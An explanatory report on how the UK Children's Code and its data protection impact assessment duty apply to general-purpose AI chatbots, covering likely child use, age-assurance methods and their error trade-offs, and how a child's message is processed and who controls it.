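# Applying the UK Children's Code impact assessment to general-purpose AI chatbots

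## What the Children's Code requires

The Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, is a UK statutory code of practice for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. It contains fifteen standards for how those services handle children's personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the Code and enforced it through the UK GDPR, the data protection law the UK kept after leaving the European Union. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions. It has the same role and powers, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

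The second of the fifteen standards requires a provider to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it launches a service. A DPIA is a written assessment of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people, and of the measures against those risks. The requirement covers general-purpose chatbots that children are likely to use. A general-purpose chatbot is an AI system that answers free-form messages on almost any subject and was not designed for one task or for children. A DPIA is meant to identify harm to a child from the provider misusing what the child types. It is much less obvious that an assessment of data processing will identify harm from the chatbot's replies, such as bad advice or a conversation that becomes harmful over many turns.

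### Origins and legal force

Parliament required the Code through section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which obliges the regulator to prepare guidance on "age-appropriate design". The Act defines this as design that makes services suitable for children and meets their development needs. The definition is broad and does not mention data, but the Act limits the Code to services that process personal data. When drafting the Code, the regulator had to consider the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the different needs of children at different ages. Baroness Beeban Kidron, founder of the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, led the parliamentary debate.

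The ICO put a first draft out to consultation in April 2019, according to its *Background to the Children's Code*. The government laid the final version before Parliament on 11 June 2020. Neither House used its power to block the Code within 40 days, and it came into force on 2 September 2020. Providers then had twelve months, the longest transition the Act allows, to bring new and existing services into line, so the ICO has expected conformity since 2 September 2021.

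In her foreword to the Code (ICO, *Age appropriate design*, 2022), Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, wrote that it "is not a new law". Under section 127 of the 2018 Act, a provider does not become liable in court just because it departs from a standard. But the Code is admissible in evidence, and a court or tribunal must take into account any provision it considers relevant. The ICO must do the same when it decides whether a service has complied with data protection law. A provider that ignores the Code will therefore find it harder to show that it treats children's data fairly. The ICO can issue reprimands and enforcement notices, and for serious breaches it can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

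Any such fine is for a breach of the UK GDPR or of the separate rules on cookies and electronic marketing, not for a breach of the Code itself. The ICO therefore cannot use the Code to act against a chatbot harm that lies wholly outside data protection law.

5Rights Foundation, which campaigned for the Code, thinks the Code's legal footing is too weak. In *Five years of the Children's Code*, it credits the Code with accounts that are private by default and notifications that stay off overnight, but criticises weak enforcement and calls on the government to put the Code into primary legislation. It cites research by Steve Wood for the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics, who found that regulation does change how platforms protect children. Wood also found some companies moving away from built-in protection towards tools that children or parents have to switch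 on. 5Rights is not a neutral judge of the Code's merits, though Wood's second finding is unfavourable to the Code.

### The fifteen standards

The ICO assesses conformity against the fifteen headline standards. The longer explanations beneath them offer help but do not prescribe a method. A provider has to meet every standard relevant to its service.

| No. | Standard | What the provider must do |
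|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best interests of the child | Treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration in design |
| 2 | Data protection impact assessments | Assess and reduce the risks to children that arise from the data processing |
| 3 | Age appropriate application | Establish users' ages as firmly as the risk warrants, or protect all users as children |
| 4 | Transparency | Explain data use prominently and in language that suits the child's age |
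| 5 | Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses of children's data that evidence, industry codes, regulation or government advice counts against |
| 6 | Policies and community standards | Uphold its own published terms, age limits and content rules |
| 7 | Default settings | Set privacy to "high" by default unless it has a compelling reason not to |
| 8 | Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what it needs for the features the child is knowingly using |
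| 9 | Data sharing | Keep children's data to itself unless it has a compelling reason to disclose it |
| 10 | Geolocation | Leave location tracking off by default and show the child when it is on |
| 11 | Parental controls | Tell the child about them, and show a clear sign when a parent is monitoring |
| 12 | Profiling | Leave it off by default, and allow it only with protection against harmful effects |
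| 13 | Nudge techniques | Refrain from steering children into giving up data or privacy |
| 14 | Connected toys and devices | Include tools that make conformity with the Code possible |
| 15 | Online tools | Give children easy ways to exercise their data rights and report concerns |

Nearly all of these requirements concern how data is handled. Two standards come closer to addressing what a child reads on the screen. The sixth requires providers to follow their own content policies, and the full wording of the twelfth lists content that damages a child's health or wellbeing as an example of the harmful effects of profiling.

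### The data protection impact assessment

The duty to write a DPIA is older than the Code and does not depend on it. It comes from Article 35 of the UK GDPR, in the section headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. "Processing" covers anything an organisation does with such data, from collecting and storing it to analysing and sharing it. Where a type of processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must assess its impact before the processing starts. New technologies get a special mention as a likely source of such risk. Under Article 35(7) the assessment must contain at least:

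- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the controller is pursuing;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary for those purposes and proportionate to them;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it is;
- the measures planned against those risks, including safeguards, security and ways of demonstrating compliance.

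Standard 2 of the Code turns these contents into a procedure of seven steps and gives each of them a focus on children.

1. **Identify the need for a DPIA.** The provider begins early in the design and finishes before launch. It must also do a DPIA when it plans significant changes to the processing in an existing service.
2. **Describe the processing.** The description covers the ages of the children likely to use the service, the intended benefits for them and the commercial interests involved. It also covers any profiling, any inferences about the child, and any special category data, meaning especially sensitive data such as that on health or religion.
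3. **Consider consultation.** The ICO expects larger organisations to seek the views of children and parents in most cases. One that decides against it must record the decision and be ready to justify it.
4. **Assess necessity and proportionality.** Here the provider names its legal basis for using the data and explains how it conforms to each of the fifteen standards. It also sets out its measures to ensure accuracy, avoid bias and explain its use of AI.
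5. **Identify and assess risks.** The provider considers how likely and how severe each harm to children would be, using a list that runs from grooming to lost sleep. A small chance of serious harm can count as high risk, and so can a high chance of lesser harm.
6. **Identify measures to mitigate the risks.** The standards are the minimum. The provider should look for safeguards that work even if no child ever reads the privacy notice.
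7. **Sign off, record and integrate the outcomes.** If the organisation has a data protection officer, it records that officer's independent advice before making final decisions. It then builds the agreed measures into the design.

The steps for description, necessity, risk and mitigation closely follow Article 35(7). The Code adds a check against each standard, a list of harms to children, and stronger encouragement to consult, since Article 35 calls for users' views only "where appropriate". The ICO also warns providers against treating the assessment as a box to tick after the design is finished.

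A chatbot's impact assessment is unlikely to end at launch. Article 35(11) requires the controller to carry out a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. Replacing the underlying model can change how a chatbot behaves towards a child even if the company collects the same data, so a model change is a good time for a review.

Article 35 requires a DPIA only where processing is "likely" to result in a high risk, but the ICO holds that every service within the Code's scope must write one. The legal test is whether a type of processing tends to be high-risk, even if a particular service is not in fact dangerous, and the ICO says services that children use "inevitably" involve such processing. Article 35(4) obliges the regulator to publish a list of operations that always need a DPIA. The ICO's list includes using children's data for marketing, profiling or other automated decisions,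 and offering online services directly to children. A chatbot company is unlikely to avoid the requirement by arguing that its terms exclude children and that it therefore offers them nothing directly, because the ICO's criteria also include innovative technology and large-scale profiling. Article 35(3) separately requires a DPIA for large-scale processing of special category data, and people often write to chatbots about their health.

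Article 35 does not require controllers to file or publish their DPIAs, and the ICO describes publication only as good practice. However, Article 36, on prior consultation, requires a controller to consult the regulator before it starts processing if its DPIA indicates that the risk to people would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce it. The ICO interprets this to mean that the duty arises when a provider has identified a high risk that it is not mitigating, although the literal wording might cover any service that would be high-risk without its safeguards.

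In a consultation, the controller sends the regulator the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, and the planned safeguards. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use its enforcement powers. The weakness of this process is that a provider triggers it only by reporting, in its own DPIA, a high risk it has not dealt with. A provider that misses a danger, or scores it too low, sends the regulator nothing. The ICO can still investigate without a consultation, as it did with Snap's DPIA for its My AI chatbot.

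### How a chatbot differs from the services the Code was written around

The Code was written with social media, games, streaming services and connected toys in mind, and the ICO's worked examples of a DPIA cover an online shop, a mobile game and a connected toy. The provider of a shop or game can review the catalogue or levels before a child uses the service. On social media, users supply the content, but each post is a fixed item that a moderator can inspect and remove, and the company's use of data mostly determines which items reach which child. A chatbot generates new text for each user from the latest message and the conversation so far, and it may answer the same question differently the next day, so no assessor can read in advance everything it will tell children. What the child types is also both personal data and the text the chatbot uses to produce its reply, which makes it harder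 to separate the use of data from the content. The ICO calls its standards technology-neutral, so these differences don't take a chatbot outside the Code, but they mean that the worked examples give its provider little help.

### The law at the end of 2026

Parliament has since put part of the Code's thinking into the UK GDPR. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, amends Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. A controller whose online service children are likely to access must now take the "children's higher protection matters" into account when choosing safeguards. These are "how children can best be protected and supported when using the services", and the fact that children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, and that they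 have different needs at different ages.

Unlike the Code, this is binding law, and a controller that disregards it breaches the UK GDPR directly. Its scope is less clear. The phrase about protecting and supporting children does not mention data, so it could be read broadly enough to cover a chatbot's replies. But the controller has to consider the phrase only when choosing measures under Article 25, and those measures exist to implement the data protection principles.

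In its guidance *Data protection by design and by default*, updated on the day the change took effect, the ICO says that the new duty applies to the same services as the Code and that a provider that already conforms to the Code is likely to comply. The ICO also gives the example of a social media company that adds an AI chat interface. The company completes a DPIA and a cycle of rigorous testing before launch, then initially releases the feature to a small group of customers. Even in this chatbot example, the ICO ties the harm to the use of personal data. The testing is meant to reduce the risk that the chat function exposes personal information, or causes discrimination or harm "through using that information".

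The DPIA duty has not changed. In July 2026, the operative wording of Article 35 of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) was the same as before the 2025 Act. All the Act's data protection provisions were in force by August, according to the official business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

On 15 May 2026 the ICO updated its brief and detailed guidance on children's information. In a briefing on Mondaq, the law firm A&O Shearman describes the update as mostly a clarification of existing duties, with more case studies and references to the Code's standards. Organisations should avoid profiling children or making automated decisions about them "wherever possible". In an accompanying notice, the ICO encouraged organisations to check that their DPIAs include risks and mitigations specific to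 children.

The ICO has not yet updated the Code to reflect the new Act. In *UK's Age Appropriate Design Code*, written for the fourth anniversary of enforcement in 2025, 5Rights Foundation expected the ICO to review the Code because of the Act, and asked for the review to cover generative AI. A&O Shearman understands that revisions will come later, and the government would have to lay them before Parliament. In June 2026, the ICO's list of planned guidance, *Children's information*, did not include a revision of the Code.

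A separate statutory code on AI may arrive sooner. Regulations of May 2026 require the ICO to write one, and it will include good practice on children's data. It had not been published by November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from it. For now, a company writing a DPIA for a chatbot has to use standards that the ICO finalised in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

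## Deciding whether children are likely to use the chatbot

The Code applies to a chatbot only if under-18s are likely to use it, so the provider has to decide whether they are before it turns to the fifteen standards. For a general-purpose chatbot open to the UK public, the answer in 2026 is almost always yes. The provider then has the harder choice of whether to find out which of its users are children or give every user the protection the Code requires for children.

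Even if children use a service, the Code applies only if it is an "information society service", which is roughly one that companies normally supply for payment, over the internet and at the user's request. According to the ICO, a free chatbot still qualifies if advertising funds it. Overseas companies are in scope if they offer the service to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. The 2018 Act excludes "preventive or counselling services", but the ICO limits this exclusion to websites and apps that specifically offer counselling or services such as health screening. General wellbeing apps stay in scope, and so, presumably, does a general-purpose chatbot, even if it comforts unhappy teenagers.

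### The test and the evidence for it

The ICO has expressed the threshold in two ways. The Code defines "likely" as "more probable than not". The ICO's separate guidance, *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, sets the test as whether a "significant number" of children use the service, where "significant" means more than a "de minimis or insignificant number". The two are consistent if the first is a standard of proof and the second a quantity. The provider has to ask whether it is more probable than not that more than a trivial number of under-18s use its chatbot. Those children can be a small minority of users, because the ICO accepts that a number may be significant in absolute terms, as a share of the service's UK users, or as a share of all UK children.

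The ICO gives no numerical threshold, but its invented case studies give some idea of scale. In one, a dating site with about two million monthly UK users finds from market research that more than 50,000 of them, or about 2.5%, are aged 15 to 17. The site concludes that this number is significant. In another, a dating site for over-50s has 200,000 monthly users and finds fewer than 20 who are under age, whom it removes immediately. This site decides that the code does not apply to it and keeps the decision under review. The ICO warns that these figures are not benchmarks.

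The evidence it suggests falls into three broad groups:

- **Data about users.** This includes any age information the provider holds, accounts it has closed because the user was too young, and complaints from parents. A chatbot company may also have less direct signs, such as users who mention their school year.
- **Research.** The provider can use published surveys or its own market research, and evidence that children use similar services. It has to judge how reliable the research is.
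- **The nature of the service.** The ICO looks at whether the content and design appeal to children, how the company markets the service and where its revenue comes from. Help with homework and role-play with fictional characters would both count towards likely access.

A provider that decides children are unlikely to use its service must be able to justify the decision, and should record and review it. A provider that decides children are likely to use the service includes that finding in the risk assessment of its DPIA.

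In the consultation on this guidance, 63% of respondents agreed that its questions and answers were useful for regulatory certainty, but the ICO received complaints that "significant number" was unclear. CIPL (2023), a think tank on data policy, objected that making providers assess the listed factors in every case would be disproportionate, particularly for essential services. It also pointed out that the case studies concerned dating, pornography, games and social media, where children's interest is obvious. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a bank's website but much less so for a popular chatbot, whose provider can use published surveys to establish within a few hours whether children are likely to use it.

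The ICO says that what counts as significant varies with the size of the service, the number of likely child users and "the data processing risks the service poses to children". It does not mention the risks of what the service might tell them. A chatbot that deletes every conversation but talks freely about self-harm would therefore look less urgent on this test than it should. This could matter for a small chatbot, but it rarely matters for a large one, because the number of children using it is enough to bring it into scope.

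The Online Safety Act has a separate access assessment, and some chatbots fall outside the Act, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains.

### Why an age limit in the terms does not settle it

A chatbot with a "13+" rule can still fall under the Code, which protects everyone under 18. A provider that allows 13- to 17-year-olds to use its chatbot has practically conceded that children are likely to use it. From age 13, children in the UK can consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent, but that threshold does not affect the Code's scope.

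A provider whose terms exclude under-18s is still in scope of the Code if under-18s use the service anyway, because the ICO looks at who uses it in reality. Asking users to declare that they are adults does not change this, since the ICO does not accept self-declaration as proof that children cannot get in. According to the ICO, Parliament chose the words "likely to be accessed" so that the Code would cover services children were actually using. Rules in other countries had left these services out because they covered only services designed for children.

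Under the guidance, a provider that finds children using its adult-only chatbot can either apply the Code's principles to all users in a proportionate way or introduce age checks effective enough that children are no longer likely to access it. If it does the latter, the Code stops applying. Leaving the age limit unenforced is itself a failure to conform to Standard 6, which requires providers to uphold their published terms.

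### How many UK children use chatbots

The best recent evidence comes from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November 2026 by Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range for the 81% as 11 to 17, but the fuller accounts give 8 to 17.) The figure for adults in Great Britain was 64%.

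A Bengali-language bdnews24.com article (2026) on the research reports that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day and 82% every week. They used them to ask questions and explore their interests (54%) and for schoolwork (53%). Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried role-play, which included asking the chatbot to behave like a person. Only 9% of child users went to chatbots for company or someone to talk to. That figure may understate how personal the conversations become because, as Children of the Digital Age points out, a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of it as company.

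An earlier survey by the online safety charity Internet Matters found lower use. *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that 64% of a representative sample of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 were using chatbots in April and May 2025. ChatGPT was the most popular at 43%, followed by Google's Gemini at 32% and Snapchat's My AI at 31% (Windows Report, *Kids Are Using AI Chatbots for More Than Homework*). My AI is inside an app that many children already have, so they can come across it without looking for a chatbot. Nearly a quarter of the children who used chatbots had asked one for advice, and 12% said they talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to.

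Use has probably grown, but the difference between 64% and 81% in surveys about sixteen months apart is not a reliable measure of how much. The surveys covered different ages and may not have asked the same question, and wording can change the result a lot. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a poll of 2,087 teenagers for the BBC, published in October, in which only 60% said they currently used generative AI. Someone who tried a chatbot once in July would count as a user for Ofcom but might not describe themselves as a current one. The disagreement hardly matters for the Code, because even 60% is far above "de minimis".

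These surveys measure the use of chatbots in general, so a provider still has to consider whether children use its own. If employers buy a chatbot for staff and only work accounts can open it, the provider could reasonably conclude that children do not use it. The provider of a free, public chatbot would need strong evidence to conclude the same, because it would have to show that children who use rival chatbots avoid this one.

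The largest companies cannot easily claim not to know that children use AI tools. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google's own survey, published in November 2026, of more than 6,000 UK teenagers, two thirds of whom used AI tools at least a couple of times a week. The ICO says it is more likely to take formal action against a provider that has not taken proper steps despite "clear evidence or constructive knowledge" of likely child users and clear evidence of significant risk. Constructive knowledge means what a company ought to have known, and any chatbot company ought to know Ofcom's findings by now.

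### How developers establish who is a child

Developers use four main methods to establish a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, where the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. In age prediction, a model uses signals such as what the user writes and when to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. A document or face check provides stronger proof, usually from someone who wants to overturn a prediction. With a supervised account, a parent vouches for the child and controls some of the settings.

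The six main developers had adopted different combinations of these by the start of 2026. They revise their rules often, so a DPIA that compares a chatbot with its rivals should record the date of each rule it relies on.

| Developer | Minimum age | How it identified children at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Stated age, plus a prediction model that uses the age of the account, times of use and patterns of activity. Adults it wrongly flags can verify their age, for example with a selfie. Parents can link their account to a teenager's |
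| Google (Gemini) | 13 for a standard account | Stated age, and supervised Family Link accounts for younger children. In the US, Google had begun to estimate age from searches and YouTube viewing |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 18 | Users confirm that they are adults. Classifiers flag users who say in conversation that they are under 18, and Anthropic closes accounts it confirms as minors' |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 | Stated age, plus prediction to find teenagers who claim to be adults. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters |
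| Character.AI | 13 in the UK, but 18 for open-ended chat since November 2025 | Stated age, its own prediction model and an outside verification company |
| xAI (Grok) | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Mainly stated age |

The announcements of these systems did not include error rates. OpenAI and Google named the kinds of signal their models use, but not the share of under-18s they miss or the share of adults they wrongly flag. Meta and Character.AI described prediction in even more general terms. Anthropic explained what happens when a user admits to being a child, which leaves out children who never mention it. xAI had no comparable prediction system. An assessor completing a DPIA needs both error rates, not just a single accuracy figure. The rates should be measured on UK users whose real ages the company knows, and broken down by age. The assessor also needs to know how long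 the model takes to make a prediction, because a new account has no history to judge and a child's first conversations may be over before the prediction arrives.

Children can easily get around self-declared age checks. For its 2025 research, Internet Matters set up accounts on ChatGPT, My AI and Character.AI for an imaginary 12-year-old boy, gave his age as 14 to meet the minimum of 13, and used the chatbots every day for 17 days. Children have also told the ICO that many platforms either do not ask for a date of birth or accept only ages above the minimum, which encourages them to lie.

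In its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), the ICO is sceptical of both cheaper methods, self-declaration and age prediction. The update concerns social media and video platforms, but much of its reasoning also applies to chatbots. The ICO considers self-declaration on its own inappropriate for services likely to pose high risks to children. It also asked six organisations about age prediction, which it calls profiling for age assurance, and found that only two used it to remove under-13s. Those two analysed the text that users uploaded and sent suspicious accounts to human reviewers. On the evidence so far, the ICO thinks profiling "cannot replace a robust age gate where it is required". It is open to profiling alongside such a gate if the company can show that its use of children's information is necessary and proportionate and that the system works.

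Children are becoming familiar with the stronger checks. Ofcom found that popular services had asked 51% of their users aged 8 to 17 for proof of age, up from 41% before the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Facial age estimation was the most common method. Only 5% said they had got round an age check, though 16% thought they could. Children may under-report this. In the previous six months, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. People use VPNs for many other reasons, so this figure doesn't measure evasion.

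### The choice in Standard 3

Once a chatbot is in scope, Standard 3 lets its provider either establish users' ages "with a level of certainty that is appropriate to the risks" its data processing creates for children, or apply the standards to all users. This choice affects every later part of the DPIA.

If the provider applies the standards to everyone, it needs no face scans, identity documents or models that infer age, and no child loses protection because the system took them for an adult. Most of the standards take little away from adults, who can still use the chatbot much as before if privacy settings start high, location tracking starts off and the privacy notice is easy to read. A chatbot that keeps less of what people type is also safer for adults.

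The fifteen standards mostly govern data, so a provider that applied all of them to every user would still have to decide whether the chatbot should discuss sex, drugs or suicide differently with a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old. Giving everyone replies suitable for a 12-year-old would deny adults frank information that they are entitled to and may need, while giving everyone the adult replies would leave children with good privacy settings but no protection in the conversation itself. Treating all users alike also fails to distinguish an 8-year-old from a 17-year-old, whose needs differ about as much as those of a 17-year-old and an adult.

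Establishing age allows the provider to make those distinctions, but it requires more data. A model that predicts age from conversations has to analyse what everyone writes, including adults. This is profiling, so under Standard 12 the provider needs a compelling reason to have it on by default. Protecting children is a plausible reason, but the provider would still have to explain in the DPIA why a less intrusive method would not be enough.

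Standard 3 ties the required certainty about a user's age to the risks that arise from data processing, but the main reason to know a chatbot user's age is often the content of the replies. A provider that collected very little data could therefore argue that the Code required only a weak age check, however dangerous the conversations. That argument is weaker if the chatbot generates its replies from the child's own messages, since this is also data processing, but the text of the standard does not rule it out.

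For most general-purpose chatbots, the most sensible approach is probably to combine protections for all users with age checks for some features. The ICO allows a provider to treat parts of a service differently according to their data risks. A company could give every user high privacy settings, start new accounts on the child's version of the chatbot, and require a robust age check only for features that it considers unsuitable for children, such as sexual role-play. Age prediction would then serve as a backup.

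### What prediction errors cost: a worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 8 million UK users, of whom 1 million are under 18. If its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 100,000 minors and flags 350,000 adults as under 18.

The predictor correctly flags 900,000 of the 1 million minors and misses the other 100,000, who continue to use the service as adults. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 7 million adults, or 350,000 people, who are given the child's version. Of the 1.25 million people flagged, 72% are children and 28% are adults.

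That 72% depends on both how many children use the service and how good the model is. If only 500,000 of the 8 million users were under 18, the same predictor would flag 450,000 children and 375,000 adults, and the proportion would fall to 55%. A provider therefore cannot use a figure like this from another company's service in its own DPIA.

A child whom the predictor wrongly classifies as an adult gets the adult settings. Depending on the service, that could mean longer storage of conversations, a memory that builds a picture of the child over months, sexual content or personalised advertising. The harm can build up with use. If these misclassified children used the chatbot as often as the children in Ofcom's survey, about 35,000 of them would use the adult version every day. The provider may also stop looking for them, because its records show them as adults.

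When the predictor wrongly flags an adult as a child, they lose features or get guarded answers, perhaps about sexual health or medication. To undo the mistake, they may have to submit a selfie or an identity document. If four in five of the 350,000 wrongly flagged adults did so, the provider or its contractor would have to handle 280,000 checks. Those who have no suitable document, or do not want to link their identity to their conversations, would stay on the child's version or leave. These harms are usually less serious for each person than the harm to a child the predictor misses, but they affect many more people.

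The provider can make one error less common, but the other more common, by changing how confident the model must be before it flags someone. The first and third rows below show this effect with invented rates.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children | Flagged users who are children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 2% | 200,000 | 140,000 | 85% |
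| Original | 90% | 5% | 100,000 | 350,000 | 72% |
| Stricter | 95% | 10% | 50,000 | 700,000 | 58% |

Moving from the looser setting to the original catches 100,000 more children and flags 210,000 more adults, or about two adults for each child. Moving from the original to the stricter setting catches another 50,000 children and flags 350,000 more adults, or seven for each child. Whether seven is too many depends on what happens to the adults who are flagged and the children who are missed. The stricter setting looks reasonable if the child's version is nearly as good for an adult and the age check is quick and private. It is much harder to defend if flagged adults lose most of the service. The DPIA should therefore report the error rates and explain why the provider chose its setting.

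The average also doesn't show which children the predictor misses. Suppose 400,000 of the minors are 16 or 17 and the other 600,000 are younger. If the model misses 10% of both groups, 60,000 of the children on adult settings are under 16. If it misses 20% of the older group and about 3% of the younger one, the overall catch rate is still 90%, but only about 20,000 of the children on adult settings are under 16. The second model is much safer, but people outside the company couldn't tell which one it had if it published only the 90% figure.

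Appeals also add errors. If 5% of the 900,000 correctly flagged children passed the age check, perhaps with an older sibling's help, another 45,000 would move to the adult version, raising the number of children using it from 100,000 to 145,000. The 5% is the share of children who told Ofcom they had got round an age check on any popular service, so it is only a rough guide for chatbots.

Prediction alone is unlikely to take an "18+" chatbot outside the Code's scope. If the provider in this example closed all 1.25 million flagged accounts, 100,000 of its remaining 6.75 million users, about 1.5%, would still be children. That is a smaller share than in the ICO's example of a dating site with 50,000 under-age users, but twice the number. The ICO's figures are not a benchmark, but it would be difficult to call 100,000 children insignificant, and the provider would still need a DPIA that covered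 them.

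## Describing the data use and checking it against the fifteen standards

Once a provider accepts that children use its chatbot, the DPIA has to describe what happens to their data. A line such as "we process prompts to provide the service" is too general, because the provider may use one message for ten or so purposes, each with its own risks. Following a single message through the system is a good way to find them all.

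### One message from a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old types this at half past one in the morning: "Can you test me on biology? I couldn't sleep again and Mum thinks my anxiety tablets have stopped working." The message contains health information and the mother's opinion. The provider receives it along with the child's account details, the time and information about the phone. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, lists all of these, and OpenAI works out the user's general area from the IP address. A run of messages at that hour would also confirm that the child sleeps badly.

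Before the model processes the message, the provider's software adds text that the child doesn't see. This includes standing instructions on how the model should behave, usually called the system prompt. These instructions are often the same for everyone, but they include personal data if the provider adds, for example, that the user is probably under 18. If the chatbot has a memory, the software may also add details from earlier conversations, such as a friend's name or the parents' separation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini can generate "personalised insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information in them to personalise its replies.

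Safety filters check the message, and often the reply, for signs of danger. A filter might label this message as a possible mental health concern. The label is new personal data about the child's health. The child did not type it, and it may be wrong. OpenAI monitors content for misuse and to prevent harm, and it can alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's if it detects a serious safety concern.

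The model then generates a reply from all this text. While doing so, it may send a query based on the child's words to a search engine or another outside service. The reply is also personal data if it is about the child, and it can add errors, for instance by stating the mother's guess about the tablets as fact. Google lists generated text, chat summaries and "model thinking steps" among the data it collects.

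The provider keeps the child's message after the chat ends. OpenAI stores conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days unless it needs to keep them longer for safety, legal or similar reasons. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default. Human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to judge the quality and safety of the replies. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before contractors see it, but a chat that names a school and a medicine could still identify a child. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

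Both companies may also train future models on the message. OpenAI lets users opt out. Google links training to "Keep activity", the setting that also saves chat history.

Providers could also use chat data for advertising. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and OpenAI's European policy does not list other companies' advertising among its purposes for using data. Outside Europe, OpenAI uses data from advertisers to personalise ads for people on its Free and Go plans, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising in chatbots, warns that these systems may infer things that a person has not stated and would not expect them to infer. If a provider showed an ad for a sleep remedy because of what the child wrote in the example message, it would be using the child's health data for advertising.

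### Who is responsible when one company uses another's model

ChatGPT and Gemini are the simple case, because the company that developed the model also runs the chatbot. The controllers for UK users are the American companies OpenAI OpCo, LLC and Google LLC. Their Irish subsidiaries are controllers only for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so an assessment those subsidiaries wrote for EU users would not by itself meet the UK duty.

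Suppose instead that the child is using a homework app, and that the app's maker pays to use another company's closed model, one that outsiders can use but cannot inspect or freely alter. The model's developer might be a processor, which handles data only on the controller's instructions. It might also be a joint controller, which shares decisions about why and how to use the data. In the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the regulator says that this depends on who has real influence over each use of the data, whatever the contract says. Applied to the example message, its analysis gives roughly this result:

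| Stage | Likely controller | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, account details, app's own instructions | App maker | It decides what to collect from children and for what purpose |
| Memory | App maker | It chose to offer the feature, even if the developer hosts the data |
| Safety filters | App maker for its own filters; both companies for filters built into the model service | The app maker may be unable to see or change the developer's filters |
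| Model and reply | Probably both companies | The developer's choices about training and safety largely determine how the model handles the message |
| Logs and human review | Each company for the copies it keeps for its own purposes | A developer that keeps chats to study misuse has its own purpose |
| Training the developer's general models | Developer | The purpose is the developer's own |
| Advertising in the app | App maker, and any advertising company that uses the data for itself | Each decides on its own use |

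Developers dislike the idea of joint control. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* summarises 16 responses to its consultation. Developers accept that they are controllers when they build a model, but the technology sector mostly argued that a developer becomes a processor once a customer puts the model to use, because the customer decides the purpose. A trade body added that the stronger company in a joint arrangement could push its obligations onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers do not have to share every responsibility equally. It also rejected the argument that a developer training on a customer's data is only a processor because the customer benefits from the better model.

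The ICO's view seems more realistic for a children's app. The maker of a small homework app did not choose the training data and probably cannot find out how the model was tested on teenagers. The developers' argument is stronger when they give customers detailed information and real control over the settings.

The app maker should therefore ask the developer what it logs, who reviews chats, whether it trains on them and how its filters treat minors. OpenAI's public privacy policy does not cover these points, because it excludes content that OpenAI handles for business customers through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use its models. If the developer refuses to answer, the ICO suggests the app maker recognise that it does not control that part of the processing and identify who does. The ICO also warns against grouping processing activities that have different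 aims or risks, and suggests that separate DPIAs may help to mark the boundaries between them.

### Why free text brings in special category data

A chatbot's designer can't avoid collecting health data just by not asking about health, as the designer of a sign-up form can, because children can type anything into an open text box. Ofcom found that children turn to chatbots for companionship, but they also reveal personal details in ordinary requests, such as the request for help with biology in the example message. Other children will mention their religion while asking about a festival, or their sexuality while asking about a crush.

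Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. A tired 14-year-old is unlikely to remember this warning, and it does not change the legal status of what the child types. The provider could use a filter to remove sensitive passages, but the filter would have to process them first, and the chatbot would often need those passages to give a sensible answer.

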